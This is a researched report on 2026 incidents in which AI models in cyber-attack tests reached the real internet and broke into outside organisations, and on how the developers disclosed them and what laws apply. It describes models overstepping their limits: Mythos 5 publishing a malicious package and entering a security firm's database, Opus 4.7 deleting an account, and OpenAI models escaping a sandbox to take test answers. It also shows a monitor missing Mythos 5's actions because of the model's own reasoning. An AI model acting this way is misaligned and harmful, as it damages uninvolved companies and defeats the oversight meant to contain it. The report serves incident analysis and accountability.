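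Within about 40 actions of reaching the internet, Mythos 5 decided to upload a malicious package to PyPI, the Python package registry, and wait for the fictional company to install it.

Publishing the package took far longer than planning it. The model needed an email address to open a PyPI account, and the email providers it tried required a phone number. It looked for a free number, then for money to pay for one. Anthropic says the model tried to use credentials for online payment processors and searched for cryptocurrency. These attempts failed, but it eventually found a free email service that PyPI accepted and published the package around action 1,400.

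Fifteen outside systems downloaded and ran the package. Anthropic believes all fifteen belonged to security firms that install new packages in sandboxes to check them for malicious code. While installing the package, one firm's scanner leaked its access credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into the firm's live database.

The model had not chosen this firm. Anthropic pointed out in July that the model had no information about the firm when it published the package. But the model logged in to the database in a separate step, after it had the credentials.

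PyPI's security systems removed the package in less than an hour. The run continued until it timed out, while Mythos 5 was preparing another malicious package. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing such a package on the real internet would be an attack on the real world and "NOT okay". It then concluded that the internet it had reached was simulated, and never reversed that conclusion.

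Irregular's spokesperson told Martin that the incidents at its clients had not involved "a sophisticated cyber action". Martin thought this was at odds with the "extensive lengths" Mythos 5 had gone to by Anthropic's account. They disagree partly about what counts as sophisticated. The model found no new software flaw, and a moderately skilled person could have carried out each step. But it pursued one plan through more than a thousand actions and repeated failures, which is much more than guessing a weak password. Irregular's description fits the attacks on the company with the matching name better than it fits this attack.

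### June: Anthropic's internal research model

The fourth Claude model was an unreleased, general-purpose research model that Anthropic considers roughly as capable as Mythos 5. It wrote during the run that the date appeared to be June 2026, so the run probably took place that month.

The model worked on its assigned target for about 470 actions, until the test environment shut the target down. It then tested whether the internet it could reach was real and decided that it was inside a sealed copy. On that assumption, it scanned about 9,000 targets, contacting them to see which computers answered.

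Some of the computers that answered had addresses close to that of the missing target. They belonged to outsiders, but the model took them for machines set up for other contestants in the same hacking exercise. Cloud providers rent machines to many customers, so machines with neighbouring addresses may belong to unrelated customers.

The model tried to get into several of these systems and succeeded with one, using well-known methods and credentials the company had left exposed. It downloaded files and installed a script that let it control the system remotely. Anthropic at first wrote that the model had penetrated several neighbouring systems, but on September 10 corrected the number to one.

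At action 1,238, the model recognised the name of a real company, declared it outside the exercise and stopped attacking it. It had begun breaking into the neighbouring machines more than 450 actions earlier. Anthropic's later re-runs from the same point suggest that the decision to stop was also partly luck.

Of the cases outside Google, this one most resembles Google's account of Gemini. In both, the model mistook real systems for part of the test, gained access to them, and withdrew once it had identified a real company. Anthropic's record shows that a model can do a lot before it withdraws, even when its developer can truthfully report that it stopped on realising its mistake.

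### OpenAI: an unnamed model and one real website

Irregular told OpenAI on July 29 that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet. Six days later, OpenAI published *Third-party cyber evaluations involving OpenAI models*. In one test, the fictional target had the same name as a real domain, and the model mistook the real website for part of the simulation and attacked it.

The model appears to have got in through a basic security flaw. It also found credentials and used them "to operate that same site", in OpenAI's words. This suggests that it could do more than view the site, though OpenAI doesn't say what it did with the access. Irregular, whose audit was still under way, had found no impact beyond "the affected site's own data", so the intrusion did involve that data.

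OpenAI did not name the model or date the test. The only firm limit on the date is that the test preceded Irregular's notification on July 29. OpenAI refers to "models" gaining internet access but to "the model" exploiting the website, so it is unclear how many models broke in, or in how many runs. OpenAI also did not say whether the model recognised that the site was real, or what ended the attack.

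The post also covers a separate incident at Britain's AI Security Institute, which began its test on July 25. The institute identified 19 events. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol caused two of them, and another laboratory's models caused the rest. In one of its two events, Sol reused a credential for GitHub, the code-sharing site, that another laboratory's model had left publicly accessible. In the other, it made a server holding attack code reachable from the public internet, but the setup didn't work.

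In its instructions, the institute named the simulated networks that the models could attack, but did not explain how they could use the internet access it had deliberately allowed. Neither of the two faults in Irregular's environment was involved. OpenAI's July break-in at Hugging Face differed from both cases because the models got through a working barrier.

### Meta: Muse Spark 1.1

Mann broke the news of Meta's case on August 5 in The Information, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*. People familiar with the matter told her that the model, Muse Spark 1.1, had reached the internet through an error in the test's setup. One of them said the model had breached a company's systems and made changes inside them.

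Meta confirmed the intrusion the same day but said less about it. Deccan Chronicle's *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026) quotes Meta as saying that its model had "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service" in a way that resembled the cases at other developers.

Several later accounts go further than this evidence supports. In the letter published by her office, Senator Blunt Rochester wrote that Meta itself had disclosed Muse Spark 1.1's involvement. However, SiliconANGLE credited The Information with identifying the model and reported that Meta had not specified it. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, also notes in its entry *Incident 1649* that Meta had confirmed neither the model nor the fuller account of what happened inside the company.

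The reported changes to the company's systems are even less well sourced. SiliconANGLE cites Reuters as saying that the model "altered its internal environment", but Reuters was apparently relaying Mann's article. If so, the claim comes from one anonymous person. It is plausible, since Claude models changed settings in one real system and deleted an account in another. But "changes" could mean anything from a new user account to the loss of important data, and SiliconANGLE said it was unclear whether the model had reached internal data.

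The intrusion probably happened in early July. Muse Spark 1.1 went into public preview on July 9 (Weiss, 2026), and Irregular normally tests a new model shortly before its release. The date is uncertain because Irregular also tests older models for comparison. On August 7, the senator asked Meta for a time-stamped account of events from the model's first unauthorised action to the repair of the damage. She also asked whether the model's task had been solvable as designed. The answer could help to explain why Meta's model strayed, because two of Anthropic's models had gone onto the internet after their targets became unreachable. Meta has not said publicly whether the model stopped by itself.

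### Which intrusions needed a matching name

Three of Anthropic's four cases needed only the open connection. The early Opus 4.6 found an exposed machine, the research model attacked its missing target's neighbours, and Mythos 5 reached its victim through a public registry. The Opus 4.7 and OpenAI cases needed both faults, as did at least one of Gemini's three intrusions. The published accounts conflict on Gemini's other two. Meta's case probably needed both too, judging by Irregular's account.

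In its post, Irregular focuses on the name collision and says that different models attacked the same real domain "a limited number of times". It says that the incident involved a few of its customers, which had disclosed it themselves. Opus 4.7, OpenAI's model and Meta's model therefore probably broke into the same company. Opus 4.7 found signs of earlier visitors there, including a user account whose address contained "ctf", the usual abbreviation for capture-the-flag. Anthropic suspects that other AI instances had left them. These could have been other Opus 4.7 runs or another developer's models.

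The models broke into nine organisations if each developer's cases are counted separately: four for Anthropic, three for Google and one each for OpenAI and Meta. The total falls to six if the OpenAI and Meta cases and one of Gemini's all involved the company that Opus 4.7 attacked. Neither total includes the other 14 systems that ran the Mythos 5 package.

The published evidence is too uneven to rank the models reliably by whether they stopped. Gemini does look more restrained on the published record, and Willison joked in September that it was "apparently less determined than other models". Google says that Gemini withdrew from all three companies, whereas only one of Anthropic's seven runs ended with the model deciding to leave a real company alone. But Anthropic has examined its transcripts in public and revised its account when it found mistakes, while Google has released only a few sentences.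 The models also faced different situations. The early Opus 4.6 tried to quit but could not, and Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but treated the attack as authorized. There is no comparable evidence yet for OpenAI's or Meta's models.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Name collision? | Technique | Effect | Did the model stop by itself? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | Early Claude Opus 4.6 | No | Used a password from a file on an exposed machine | Gained administrator's powers, changed settings, read one person's information | No; it ran out of tokens |
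| Probably April | Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Yes | Exploited basic weaknesses in a website | Reached several hundred database rows; deleted an account in one run | No; in the run studied most closely, the server stopped responding |
| May | Gemini (version undisclosed) | Yes for at least one of three companies; unclear for the others | Guessed one password; found credentials for two companies in a public repository | Entered three companies' protected systems; no damage, according to Google | Yes, all three times, according to Google |
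| Between April and July 23 | Claude Mythos 5 | No | Published a malicious software package | Fifteen systems ran the package; the model entered one security firm's database | No; the run timed out |
| Probably June | Anthropic's internal research model | No | Scanned about 9,000 targets; used exposed credentials and well-known methods | Downloaded one company's files and installed a remote-control script | Yes, after recognising a real company |
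| By July 29 | OpenAI model or models (unnamed) | Yes | Exploited a basic flaw; found and used credentials | Operated a real website; affected only that site's data, as far as Irregular had found | Not disclosed |
| Probably early July | Meta model, reportedly Muse Spark 1.1 | Probably | Exploited a security flaw | Reportedly changed a company's internal systems | Not disclosed |

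## July and August 2026: how the intrusions came to light

Nobody noticed the January intrusion for about seven months, or Gemini's for about two. The discoveries began with a separate test at OpenAI, in which the victim itself detected the attack.

### From Hugging Face to Irregular's clients

On July 21, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that several of its models had escaped from a sandbox during an internal hacking test and broken into Hugging Face. The models had inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to the test, and they took solutions from its database.

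Hugging Face had reported the attack the week before, without knowing whose AI was responsible. Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. OpenAI wrote that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally, but The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that staff did not realise their models had got out until Hugging Face went public. Both could be true if the team had noticed the activity but had not yet traced it to an escape. Hugging Face had already stopped the activity on its systems when the two companies made contact.

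OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own hacking tests. Anthropic began on Thursday, July 23, and that day found transcripts in which Claude might have reached the internet. By Friday it had identified three of its four incidents. On Monday, July 27, it notified Irregular and tried to notify the three affected organisations. It initially reached only two of the three, and neither had detected the intrusion.

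Irregular learned from a client that its test environment was open. It checked its logs, found that other developers' models had got out too, and told OpenAI on July 29. OpenAI had been reviewing its models' activity since the Hugging Face breach, and on July 28 it had reported that models had also used exposed credentials to get into a few accounts during other tests. It did not say whether any of those tests were Irregular's, but it later said it had learned of the incident in Irregular's environment from Irregular's notice.

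It is less clear exactly when Google found out. Irregular's spokesperson told Sabin that all "relevant labs were notified in late July", and The Irish Times' *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (2026) reports that Google was notified at the end of that month. Since Irregular received Anthropic's notice on July 27, it probably told Google between then and July 31. The spokesperson's statement also covers Meta, but the exact date Meta was notified is not public. In its August 7 letter to Meta, Senator Blunt Rochester's office questioned the company's ability to detect unusual activity as it happens.

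| Developer | When it learned of the intrusions | How it learned | First public statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | July 23–24 for three incidents; August for the January one | Its own searches | July 30 |
| OpenAI | July 29 | Notice from Irregular | August 4 |
| Meta | Late July, according to Irregular | Apparently notice from Irregular | August 5 |
| Google | Late July, probably July 27–31 | Notice from Irregular | September 18 |

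Anthropic and OpenAI each took six days to disclose their cases publicly. Meta took about a week, confirming its case on the day The Information reported it. Google disclosed nothing publicly for about seven weeks.

### Why nobody noticed sooner

In a hacking test, an attack on a real company looks much like an attack on a fictional one. Irregular compared finding the real attacks to finding a needle "in a highly suspicious haystack". A guessed password produces the same kind of log entry whether the company is real or fictional, and often only the address of the login page differs.

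There are also many transcripts to search. If Irregular ran 5,000 simulations before a release and a reviewer needed 15 minutes to skim each transcript, reading them all would take 1,250 hours, or about 36 hours for each of the company's roughly 35 employees. Irregular usually has only 48 to 72 hours for the whole job. Fifteen minutes is probably too little, since a run can include nearly 1,900 actions.

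Reviewers who skimmed would be especially likely to miss these intrusions because they usually came after hundreds of turns. In one run, Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions before it found the real company. A reviewer who read only the first few hundred actions to check that the test was working would have seen an ordinary attack on a simulated target.

Some transcripts contained warnings in the models' own words. For instance, Opus 4.7 wrote in all four of its runs that its target was real. But models also question in writing whether things are real in full simulations, so a search for such remarks would produce false alarms.

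A search for outside connections would have worked better than a search for attacks, because any successful connection to a public address is a fault in a test that is meant to be sealed. Anthropic found suspicious transcripts on the first day it looked for internet access.

Britain's AI Security Institute faced a harder version of this problem in July because it had deliberately given its models internet access, so it could not treat all outside traffic as an error. It caught the activity on July 28, three days after the test began, when its security monitoring detected unusual data transfers. According to OpenAI, the institute contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it.

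Security professionals criticized Irregular's explanation. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Justin Elze, technology chief of the consultancy TrustedSec, said that monitoring of this kind was "essentially the job they're supposed to be performing". Zack Korman, who runs an AI security company, called Irregular's account "full of excuses". The article also suggested that Irregular had contradicted itself by calling manual review insufficient and then promising more of it. That criticism is unfair, because Irregular had called manual review insufficient "though still necessary".

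The developers also had records they could have checked. Anthropic found its incidents in transcripts it already had, and acknowledges that it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

### The odds of an intrusion, and of finding one

Irregular says the incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. An evaluator that runs thousands of simulations for each new model will reach 10,000 quickly, so even a rate that low is not negligible.

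If each run has exactly a one in 10,000 chance of an intrusion, the chance that 5,000 runs all pass without one is 0.9999^5,000, or about 61%. A batch of that size therefore has about a 39% chance of at least one intrusion. Over ten such batches, the chance rises to about 99%.

This calculation assumes that every run carries the same risk and that the runs are independent, but neither was true here. The risk depended on whether the test had an open connection, whether its fictional company shared a name with a real one, and whether the model got stuck. Four of Anthropic's seven bad runs came from the same model attempting the same test.

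This kind of clustering changes the answer a lot. If nine batches in ten are properly sealed and carry no risk, while the tenth has a fault that leads to an intrusion in one run per 1,000, the average is still one in 10,000. But the chance that a randomly chosen batch has an intrusion falls from 39% to about 10%, and the faulty batch is almost certain to have at least one, with five expected. For an evaluator in this position, checking each batch's setup is much more useful than knowing the average rate. Irregular's rate is also an upper limit, so the true average may be lower than the one used here.

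Spot checks are even less likely to find an intrusion. Anthropic's first review covered 141,006 runs, six of which contained intrusions. A reviewer who read 1,000 of those transcripts at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing at least one of the six. The reviewer would have had to read about 15,400 transcripts for a 50% chance, and about 55,000 for a 95% chance.

| Transcripts checked at random, out of 141,006 | Chance that at least one of the six is among them |
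|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4% |
| 15,400 | 50% |
| 55,000 | 95% |

The probabilities in the table apply only if every transcript is equally likely to be picked and the six are the only bad runs in the pool. They cover only the chance that the sample includes a bad transcript, and the reviewer would still have to read far enough to reach the intrusion and recognise it.

The figures of one in 10,000 and six in 141,006 are averages over particular tests in which testers had told the models to attack something and had removed the usual safeguards, so they don't measure how often AI models generally attack outsiders. They also include only the intrusions that somebody later found, and may cover many runs without a working internet connection.

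### Anthropic searches again

Anthropic had wanted to disclose its incidents quickly, and there were far too many transcripts for people to read, so its first review relied on what it calls an agentic search, in which an AI agent decides where to look. Anthropic reported in September that this search had missed the set of transcripts that included the January intrusion, which the company found in August while gathering files for METR's investigation.

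The search seems to have failed in choosing which transcripts to examine, not in recognising intrusions in the ones it examined. This mistake is easy to overlook because a search of the wrong set can still return a clean and precise result. Anthropic has not said how many transcripts the search covered.

Anthropic then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as in its first review. These included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which tests the company's models for dangerous abilities, and many from tests unrelated to hacking. They also included records from reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards, and logs from subagents, the helpers a model uses for parts of a task.

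The scan first looked for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses and web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity".

Anthropic had found all four incidents before it began scanning 481 million transcripts, although The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the scan was needed to find them. Anthropic found three within two days of starting to look, and the fourth because it was gathering files for an outside investigator. The scan added some assurance that there was nothing else as bad.

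That assurance has limits, because Anthropic's wording leaves room for milder cases and the scan covered many, but not necessarily all, of its non-hacking tests. The second stage also relied on Claude to judge what other Claude models had done, and Anthropic has found that such judgements can go wrong. When it tested one of its Claude-based monitors on the Mythos 5 transcript, the monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat everything as simulated. With the reasoning removed, the monitor flagged about 50%. The big scan did find the Mythos 5 run again, but a similar case that nobody already knew about would be harder to check.

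Still, the scan makes Anthropic's count of its own incidents better supported than the other developers'. OpenAI's August account, for example, drew on an investigation that Irregular had not finished.

### Was it all one issue?

As more developers came forward, Irregular maintained that their disclosures contained nothing new. When Meta confirmed its case on August 5, an Irregular spokesperson called it the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" that Anthropic had disclosed the week before, according to Reuters. In a post later in August, Irregular wrote that all disclosures after July 30 concerned "the same underlying issue" and were "not materially separate incidents".

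Constantin argued in September that if four developers had independently lost control of four models, that would have shown something about what the models can do, whereas one badly configured test environment is a problem of managing a supplier. A reader who counted each announcement as a new kind of failure would have overestimated how many things had gone wrong.

Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that "a shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident". He is right, because the organisations that the models entered needed to know what had happened on their own systems, and knowing the common cause did not give them that information.

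Irregular's claim also holds only for the open connection, since three of Anthropic's four intrusions did not involve a shared name.

Woodward's other criticisms are more mixed. He thought Irregular contradicted itself by describing one issue and then, a little later, saying that internet access was related to many incidents at multiple organisations. But Irregular may have meant incidents outside its own tests, such as the one at the AI Security Institute. He also complained that Irregular had given three incompatible explanations for the name collision: a human oversight, an obscure domain, and the possibility that someone registers a matching name after the test is built. The first two are compatible, since people are more likely to overlook an obscure domain, and Irregular offered the third as a general lesson.

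Woodward made a stronger point about Irregular's statement that it had no evidence of a breach of "a customer's systems". Irregular's customers are the AI developers, so the statement could be true despite what happened to the outside companies. A hurried reader could easily take it to mean that nobody had been breached.

Irregular also never gave the number of incidents, using words such as "a handful" instead. The Record pointed out that the AI Security Institute, by contrast, had named the models in its own case, counted the events, said when they were detected and promised an independent review. The article overstated Irregular's silence when it added that the company had not said whether it had notified the affected third parties. Irregular's post states that it "ensured that the affected parties were notified", but gives no dates or details.

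The missing count mattered because Irregular had already refused to say whether Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were the only clients affected. When Martin asked on August 7, a spokesperson replied that the investigation was continuing and that they could not "go into further details". The spokesperson said there were "no current open issues", but would not clarify whether "issues" meant faults in the test environment or undisclosed intrusions.

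Irregular later said it had told Google about the Gemini intrusions at least a week before that exchange. An evaluator may have a duty of confidentiality to a client that hasn't spoken publicly, which could explain the refusal to answer. But confidentiality doesn't explain why Irregular wrote in its post later that month that it had waited for "public comments from all relevant customers", when Google had made none.

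## September 2026: Google's disclosure and the reporting rules

Google acknowledged the Gemini intrusions on Friday, September 18, after The Wall Street Journal asked about them. Willison presumes that somebody had tipped off the newspaper (*20 posts tagged “accidental-cyberattacks”*, 2026). Google responded to reporters instead of publishing its own account, and outlets quoted different parts of what it said.

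Heather Adkins, Google's security vice president, said that Google had made sure the three companies knew about the hacks and that it had worked with Irregular on changes to its testing. Bot Mutiny reports that she also told The Verge the model had "acted appropriately". She added that the events showed the importance of training powerful models to act responsibly, presumably meaning that Gemini stopped because of its training.

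An Irregular spokesperson confirmed to Sabin that the cause was the same as at the other developers, partly answering a question the company had refused to answer in August.

*Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (Senjo, 2026), an edited news-agency summary of the Journal's article, adds that Gemini found the exposed credentials "in two separate runs". If so, Gemini did not break into one of those two companies after recognising, in the same run, that the other was real.

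### Why Google did not publish earlier

Google told the Journal that the hacks did not warrant public disclosure because Gemini had done no harm and had stopped each intrusion once it found that the company was real. Bot Mutiny reports that Google also called the episode a case of "mistaken identity" and not misalignment, in which a model pursues aims or uses methods that its developers did not intend. Senjo reports that Google compared the process to a bug bounty, in which a company pays outsiders who privately report flaws in its systems.

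The comparison fits what happened afterwards, because the owner heard privately about a weak password and could change it. Adkins said her team had long reported problems in other people's systems, "even if it's as simple as a weak password". But a company that runs a bug bounty invites people to look for flaws and sets rules on which systems they may attack, and none of the three companies had invited Gemini to do this.

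Google's claim that there was no harm is also hard for outsiders to assess. Google and Irregular can use the transcripts to check what Gemini did, but the hacked companies have to find out how it affected them. Even if Gemini changed nothing, each company had to spend staff time working out what the intruder had seen and replacing the credentials.

Whether Gemini was misaligned is a separate question from whether Google should have told the public. An aligned model can still break into a company if its testers connect it to the internet and misinform it about its target. People outside Google had reason to want to know about that failure either way. The Verge noted that Adkins did not explain why breaking containment and attacking outside companies did not count as misalignment. Jack Cable, who runs the AI security firm Corridor, told the Journal that the larger problem was models "going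 outside the bounds of what they should be doing".

By August 5, three other developers had described the same fault, so a fourth announcement would have added little warning about it. That is a better argument for silence than the ones Google is reported to have made. Publicity might also have encouraged criminals to look for the victims. But Google could have described its case without naming the victims, as Anthropic and OpenAI had done with theirs.

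Google's silence also left the public record incomplete. In August, it showed three affected developers instead of four. In the missing case, unlike the others, the model withdrew every time, by Google's account. Researchers studying why some models stop and others continue would have wanted to see it, and it would have reflected better on Google than most of the other cases did on its rivals.

Google's own security researchers favour publication in a related situation. Its Project Zero team, which looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw, then publishes the details whether or not a fix is ready. The team argues that a deadline puts pressure on the maker and that others can learn from the flaw. Google disclosed the Gemini case well within 90 days of learning about it, but there is no sign that it had planned to do so before the Journal asked.

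### How long each developer took

Google disclosed the intrusions 49 to 53 days after hearing from Irregular, depending on which day in late July that was. Anthropic and OpenAI each took six days, so Google took at least eight times as long. Meta took five to nine days, if Irregular told it in the same few days that it told Google.

Meta confirmed its case on the day The Information reported it, so it may have had no more intention of announcing it than Google had. Anthropic's six-day delay doesn't include the January intrusion, which it found in August and disclosed in September. OpenAI's six-day delay applies only to the Irregular case. Willison links to a September report by outside researchers that OpenAI agents had attacked RubyGems, a software package registry, in May and that OpenAI had not disclosed it.

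The ranking changes if the delay is measured from the intrusion itself. The public learned of Gemini's intrusions 110 to 140 days after they happened, depending on the date in May, and of the January Claude intrusion after at least seven months. Anthropic was unaware of the Claude intrusion for most of that time. Google had not noticed Gemini's intrusions for about half of its delay, and chose not to publish for the rest.

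Britain's AI Security Institute showed that a tester could publish quickly and in detail. It released a technical paper about a week after noticing in July that other companies' models had attacked outsiders during its test. According to Willison, the paper covered 122 attempts at two challenges and included a worked example of the most serious attack. The institute ran the test itself and had direct access to the records, while Google may not have had that access at first. This difference could explain a delay of a week or two while Irregular and Google examined the runs, but hardly one of seven weeks.

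### Telling the victims, the public and the authorities

The three companies needed to hear about the intrusions more urgently than the public did, because anyone else could use the guessed password and the exposed credentials until the companies replaced them. Google has not said when it contacted the companies. Even if Google told them as soon as it heard from Irregular, they had been exposed for about two months after Gemini got in.

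Adkins said only that Google "ensured the three entities were made aware". She did not say whether Google or Irregular wrote to them, though Sabin understood her to mean that Adkins's team had. A useful notice would identify the account Gemini had used at each company, when it logged in, and which pages or files it opened. A company told only that it has a weak password might change it and never check its logs.

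The companies may also have had a legal duty to report the breaches. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation that learns of unauthorised access to personal data must normally tell its data protection authority within 72 hours, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone's rights at risk. If one of the three was subject to that law, it could not judge that risk without knowing what data Gemini had accessed. Google has not said where the companies are or whether personal data was involved.

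Google also has not said publicly whether it informed any government authority. It may have done so confidentially, because the main AI reporting laws require developers to report certain kinds of incident to officials, but not to the public.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on January 1, 2026, and was in force throughout the case. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, a threshold meant to cover only the largest models. These developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

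The law counts four things as critical safety incidents:

- somebody gains access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, and does so outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

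Gemini's intrusions do not appear to meet any of these. Nobody has reported an injury or a theft of weights. Gemini went beyond the limits its testers intended, but loss of control counts only if somebody is hurt. A model that attacks the wrong company because it misunderstands its surroundings is not deceiving its developer.

The provision on catastrophic risk comes closest in subject matter because it expressly covers a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. However, a single incident would have to contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. If Gemini had wiped the data of all three companies at a cost of $10 million each, even the combined damage would have been 3% of the $1 billion threshold.

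The deception provision is the only one that can apply without injury or damage. It might cover a model that detected it was on the real internet and hid its traffic from Google's monitors to keep going, if doing so also showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Nothing published about Gemini suggests it hid anything.

If the case had qualified, Google's deadline to report it would have fallen between August 11 and August 15. The public might still not have learned of it, because the law exempts these reports from California's public records rules. The state is due to publish anonymised annual summaries starting in 2027.

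### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act gives developers only 72 hours to report. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended law takes effect on January 1, 2027, so Google had no duties under it in 2026.

An identical case next year would probably not be reportable either, because the amended law closely follows California's definition of a critical safety incident. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 was broader. It covered a critical failure of technical or administrative controls, and a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if either gave demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. Under that wording, officials could have argued that an unsealed hacking test was a failure of controls, and Google could have replied that three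 logins with weak or exposed credentials were poor evidence of an increased risk of mass casualties or billion-dollar damage.

### The EU's AI Act and code of practice

The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold for reporting. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. The act defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to a death, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to health, property or the environment.

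The reference to fundamental rights could matter because the EU treats the protection of personal data as one. If Gemini opened files about people in Europe, regulators could argue that the intrusion breached data protection law and was therefore a serious incident. That argument would fail if Gemini saw only a company's internal test pages.

Google has also signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the act. The code's deadline for a first report depends on the type of harm. For a serious cybersecurity breach, which includes cyberattacks, a signatory has five days from when it knows that its model was involved. Google would have had to report between August 1 and August 5. The Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models on August 2.

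It is debatable whether Gemini's intrusions were serious enough to report. They affected three companies, and people ordinarily call gaining access to a protected system a breach. But Google says there was no damage, and Kerns writes that Gemini reportedly retrieved no information. The case for reporting is stronger for Claude Opus 4.7, which took hundreds of email addresses and deleted a real user's account.

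Google might also argue that the act did not apply because Gemini was still in testing. The act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Irregular's test reached the real world by accident, and the exception seems to have been written for deliberate trials. Under the code, by contrast, signatories are supposed to manage serious risks throughout a model's life, including before release. The model may also have been on the market already. Google has not identified the version, and Irregular often tests older models for comparison.

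| Rule | What a developer must report | Deadline | Deadline in Google's case | Does the Gemini case qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Deaths or injuries from loss of control or tampering with weights; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days | August 11–15 | Apparently not |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nearly the same incidents as in California | 72 hours | None; the law starts on January 1, 2027 | No |
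| EU AI Act | Deaths and serious harm; major infrastructure disruption; breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights | Without undue delay | No fixed date | Possibly, if Gemini saw personal data |
| EU code of practice | Serious incidents, with a specific deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches | Five days for such breaches | August 1–5 | Arguable |

Google may therefore have been right that it had no legal duty to publish, but it may still have had a duty to report to the AI Office. Its reported reasons don't settle whether it had that second duty. A model stopping on its own may limit the harm from a breach but doesn't undo it, and neither the act nor the code makes reporting depend on whether the model was misaligned.

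### Did anyone commit a crime?

A person who guessed a password and logged in to a stranger's protected system would risk prosecution in the United States or Britain. Neither country's law treats an AI model as a person who can commit a crime, so prosecutors would have to look at the people and companies that ran the test. A case against them would be difficult because both countries' laws depend heavily on what those people intended and knew.

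The main US law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, makes it a crime to intentionally access a computer without authorisation and obtain information from it. Courts have generally treated reading information as obtaining it, so the fact that Gemini copied no files would not be a complete defence. But Google and Irregular apparently intended the model to attack a simulated company, whose machines it had permission to enter. Under a policy the Justice Department adopted in 2022, federal prosecutors bringing such a case must be able to prove that the defendant knew the facts that made the access unauthorised, and a tester who believed the network was sealed would not have known those facts.

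In an early case under the same law, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, was convicted of releasing a program in 1988 that spread much faster than he had expected and disabled thousands of computers. An appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, ruling that prosecutors did not have to prove that he had meant to cause damage. But Morris had deliberately written the program to enter other people's computers without permission, and nobody has suggested that Google or Irregular set out to do that.

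Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 states the requirement even more plainly. A person commits its basic offence by causing a computer to perform a function with the intent of gaining access to a program or data, knowing that the access is unauthorised. The act also makes it an offence to recklessly impair a computer, but only if the person knows that what they are doing is unauthorised. A careless mistake about whether a test is connected to the internet would not be enough for either offence.

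This would change for anyone who learned about the open connection and kept running the tests. Irregular and its clients knew by the end of July, and a run started after that without a fix would have been much harder to defend. Irregular says it has corrected the fault. The law is less settled when a model writes that a target is real, as Claude Opus 4.7 did, while nobody is reading the transcript. The company then has a record that its software had identified a real victim, but no employee knew it. Both laws were written with human intruders in mind, and neither clearly covers this situation.

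The affected companies could also sue. The US act allows civil claims for losses of at least $5,000 within a year, including the cost of investigating an intrusion. Even if Gemini damaged nothing, a company could reach that sum by hiring a consultant for 12.5 hours at $400 an hour. But it would have to show intentional unauthorised access, and the act bars claims for negligently designed software.

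An ordinary negligence claim would avoid the problem of intent. The company would argue that Google or Irregular had failed to take reasonable care in running a dangerous test, and that this caused it a loss. Irregular's admission that it left internet access open by mistake would support this argument. But courts in both countries often restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, and the defendants could point to the company's own weak password or exposed credentials.

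No charge or lawsuit over the Gemini intrusions is publicly known. In August, before Google's case came out, Martin asked Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta whether any affected organisation was considering legal action and whether law enforcement had contacted them. None of the four answered. There could therefore be an investigation that isn't public, but a prosecution looks unlikely on the published facts because the law requires intent and knowledge.

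### The political response

An argument over AI regulation was already under way in Washington when Google disclosed the hacks. Kitson reports that lawmakers were debating several bills that would require safeguards, and that the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for slower development. President Trump had called fears about AI safety a "hoax", and his administration had rejected efforts to examine the leading developers more closely.

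The most direct congressional response to the Irregular intrusions had come in August, when Senator Blunt Rochester sent Meta detailed questions about its case. Google received no such questions because its case was not yet public.

American and Chinese officials met in Washington for a summit in the week after Google's disclosure. On Sunday, September 20, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the United States hoped to develop a way with China to disclose "potentially serious" AI incidents and so contribute to global stability. Kitson mentions the proposal in an article on the Gemini intrusions but does not say the intrusions prompted it. Bessent spoke two days after the news broke, but governments usually prepare summit proposals well in advance.

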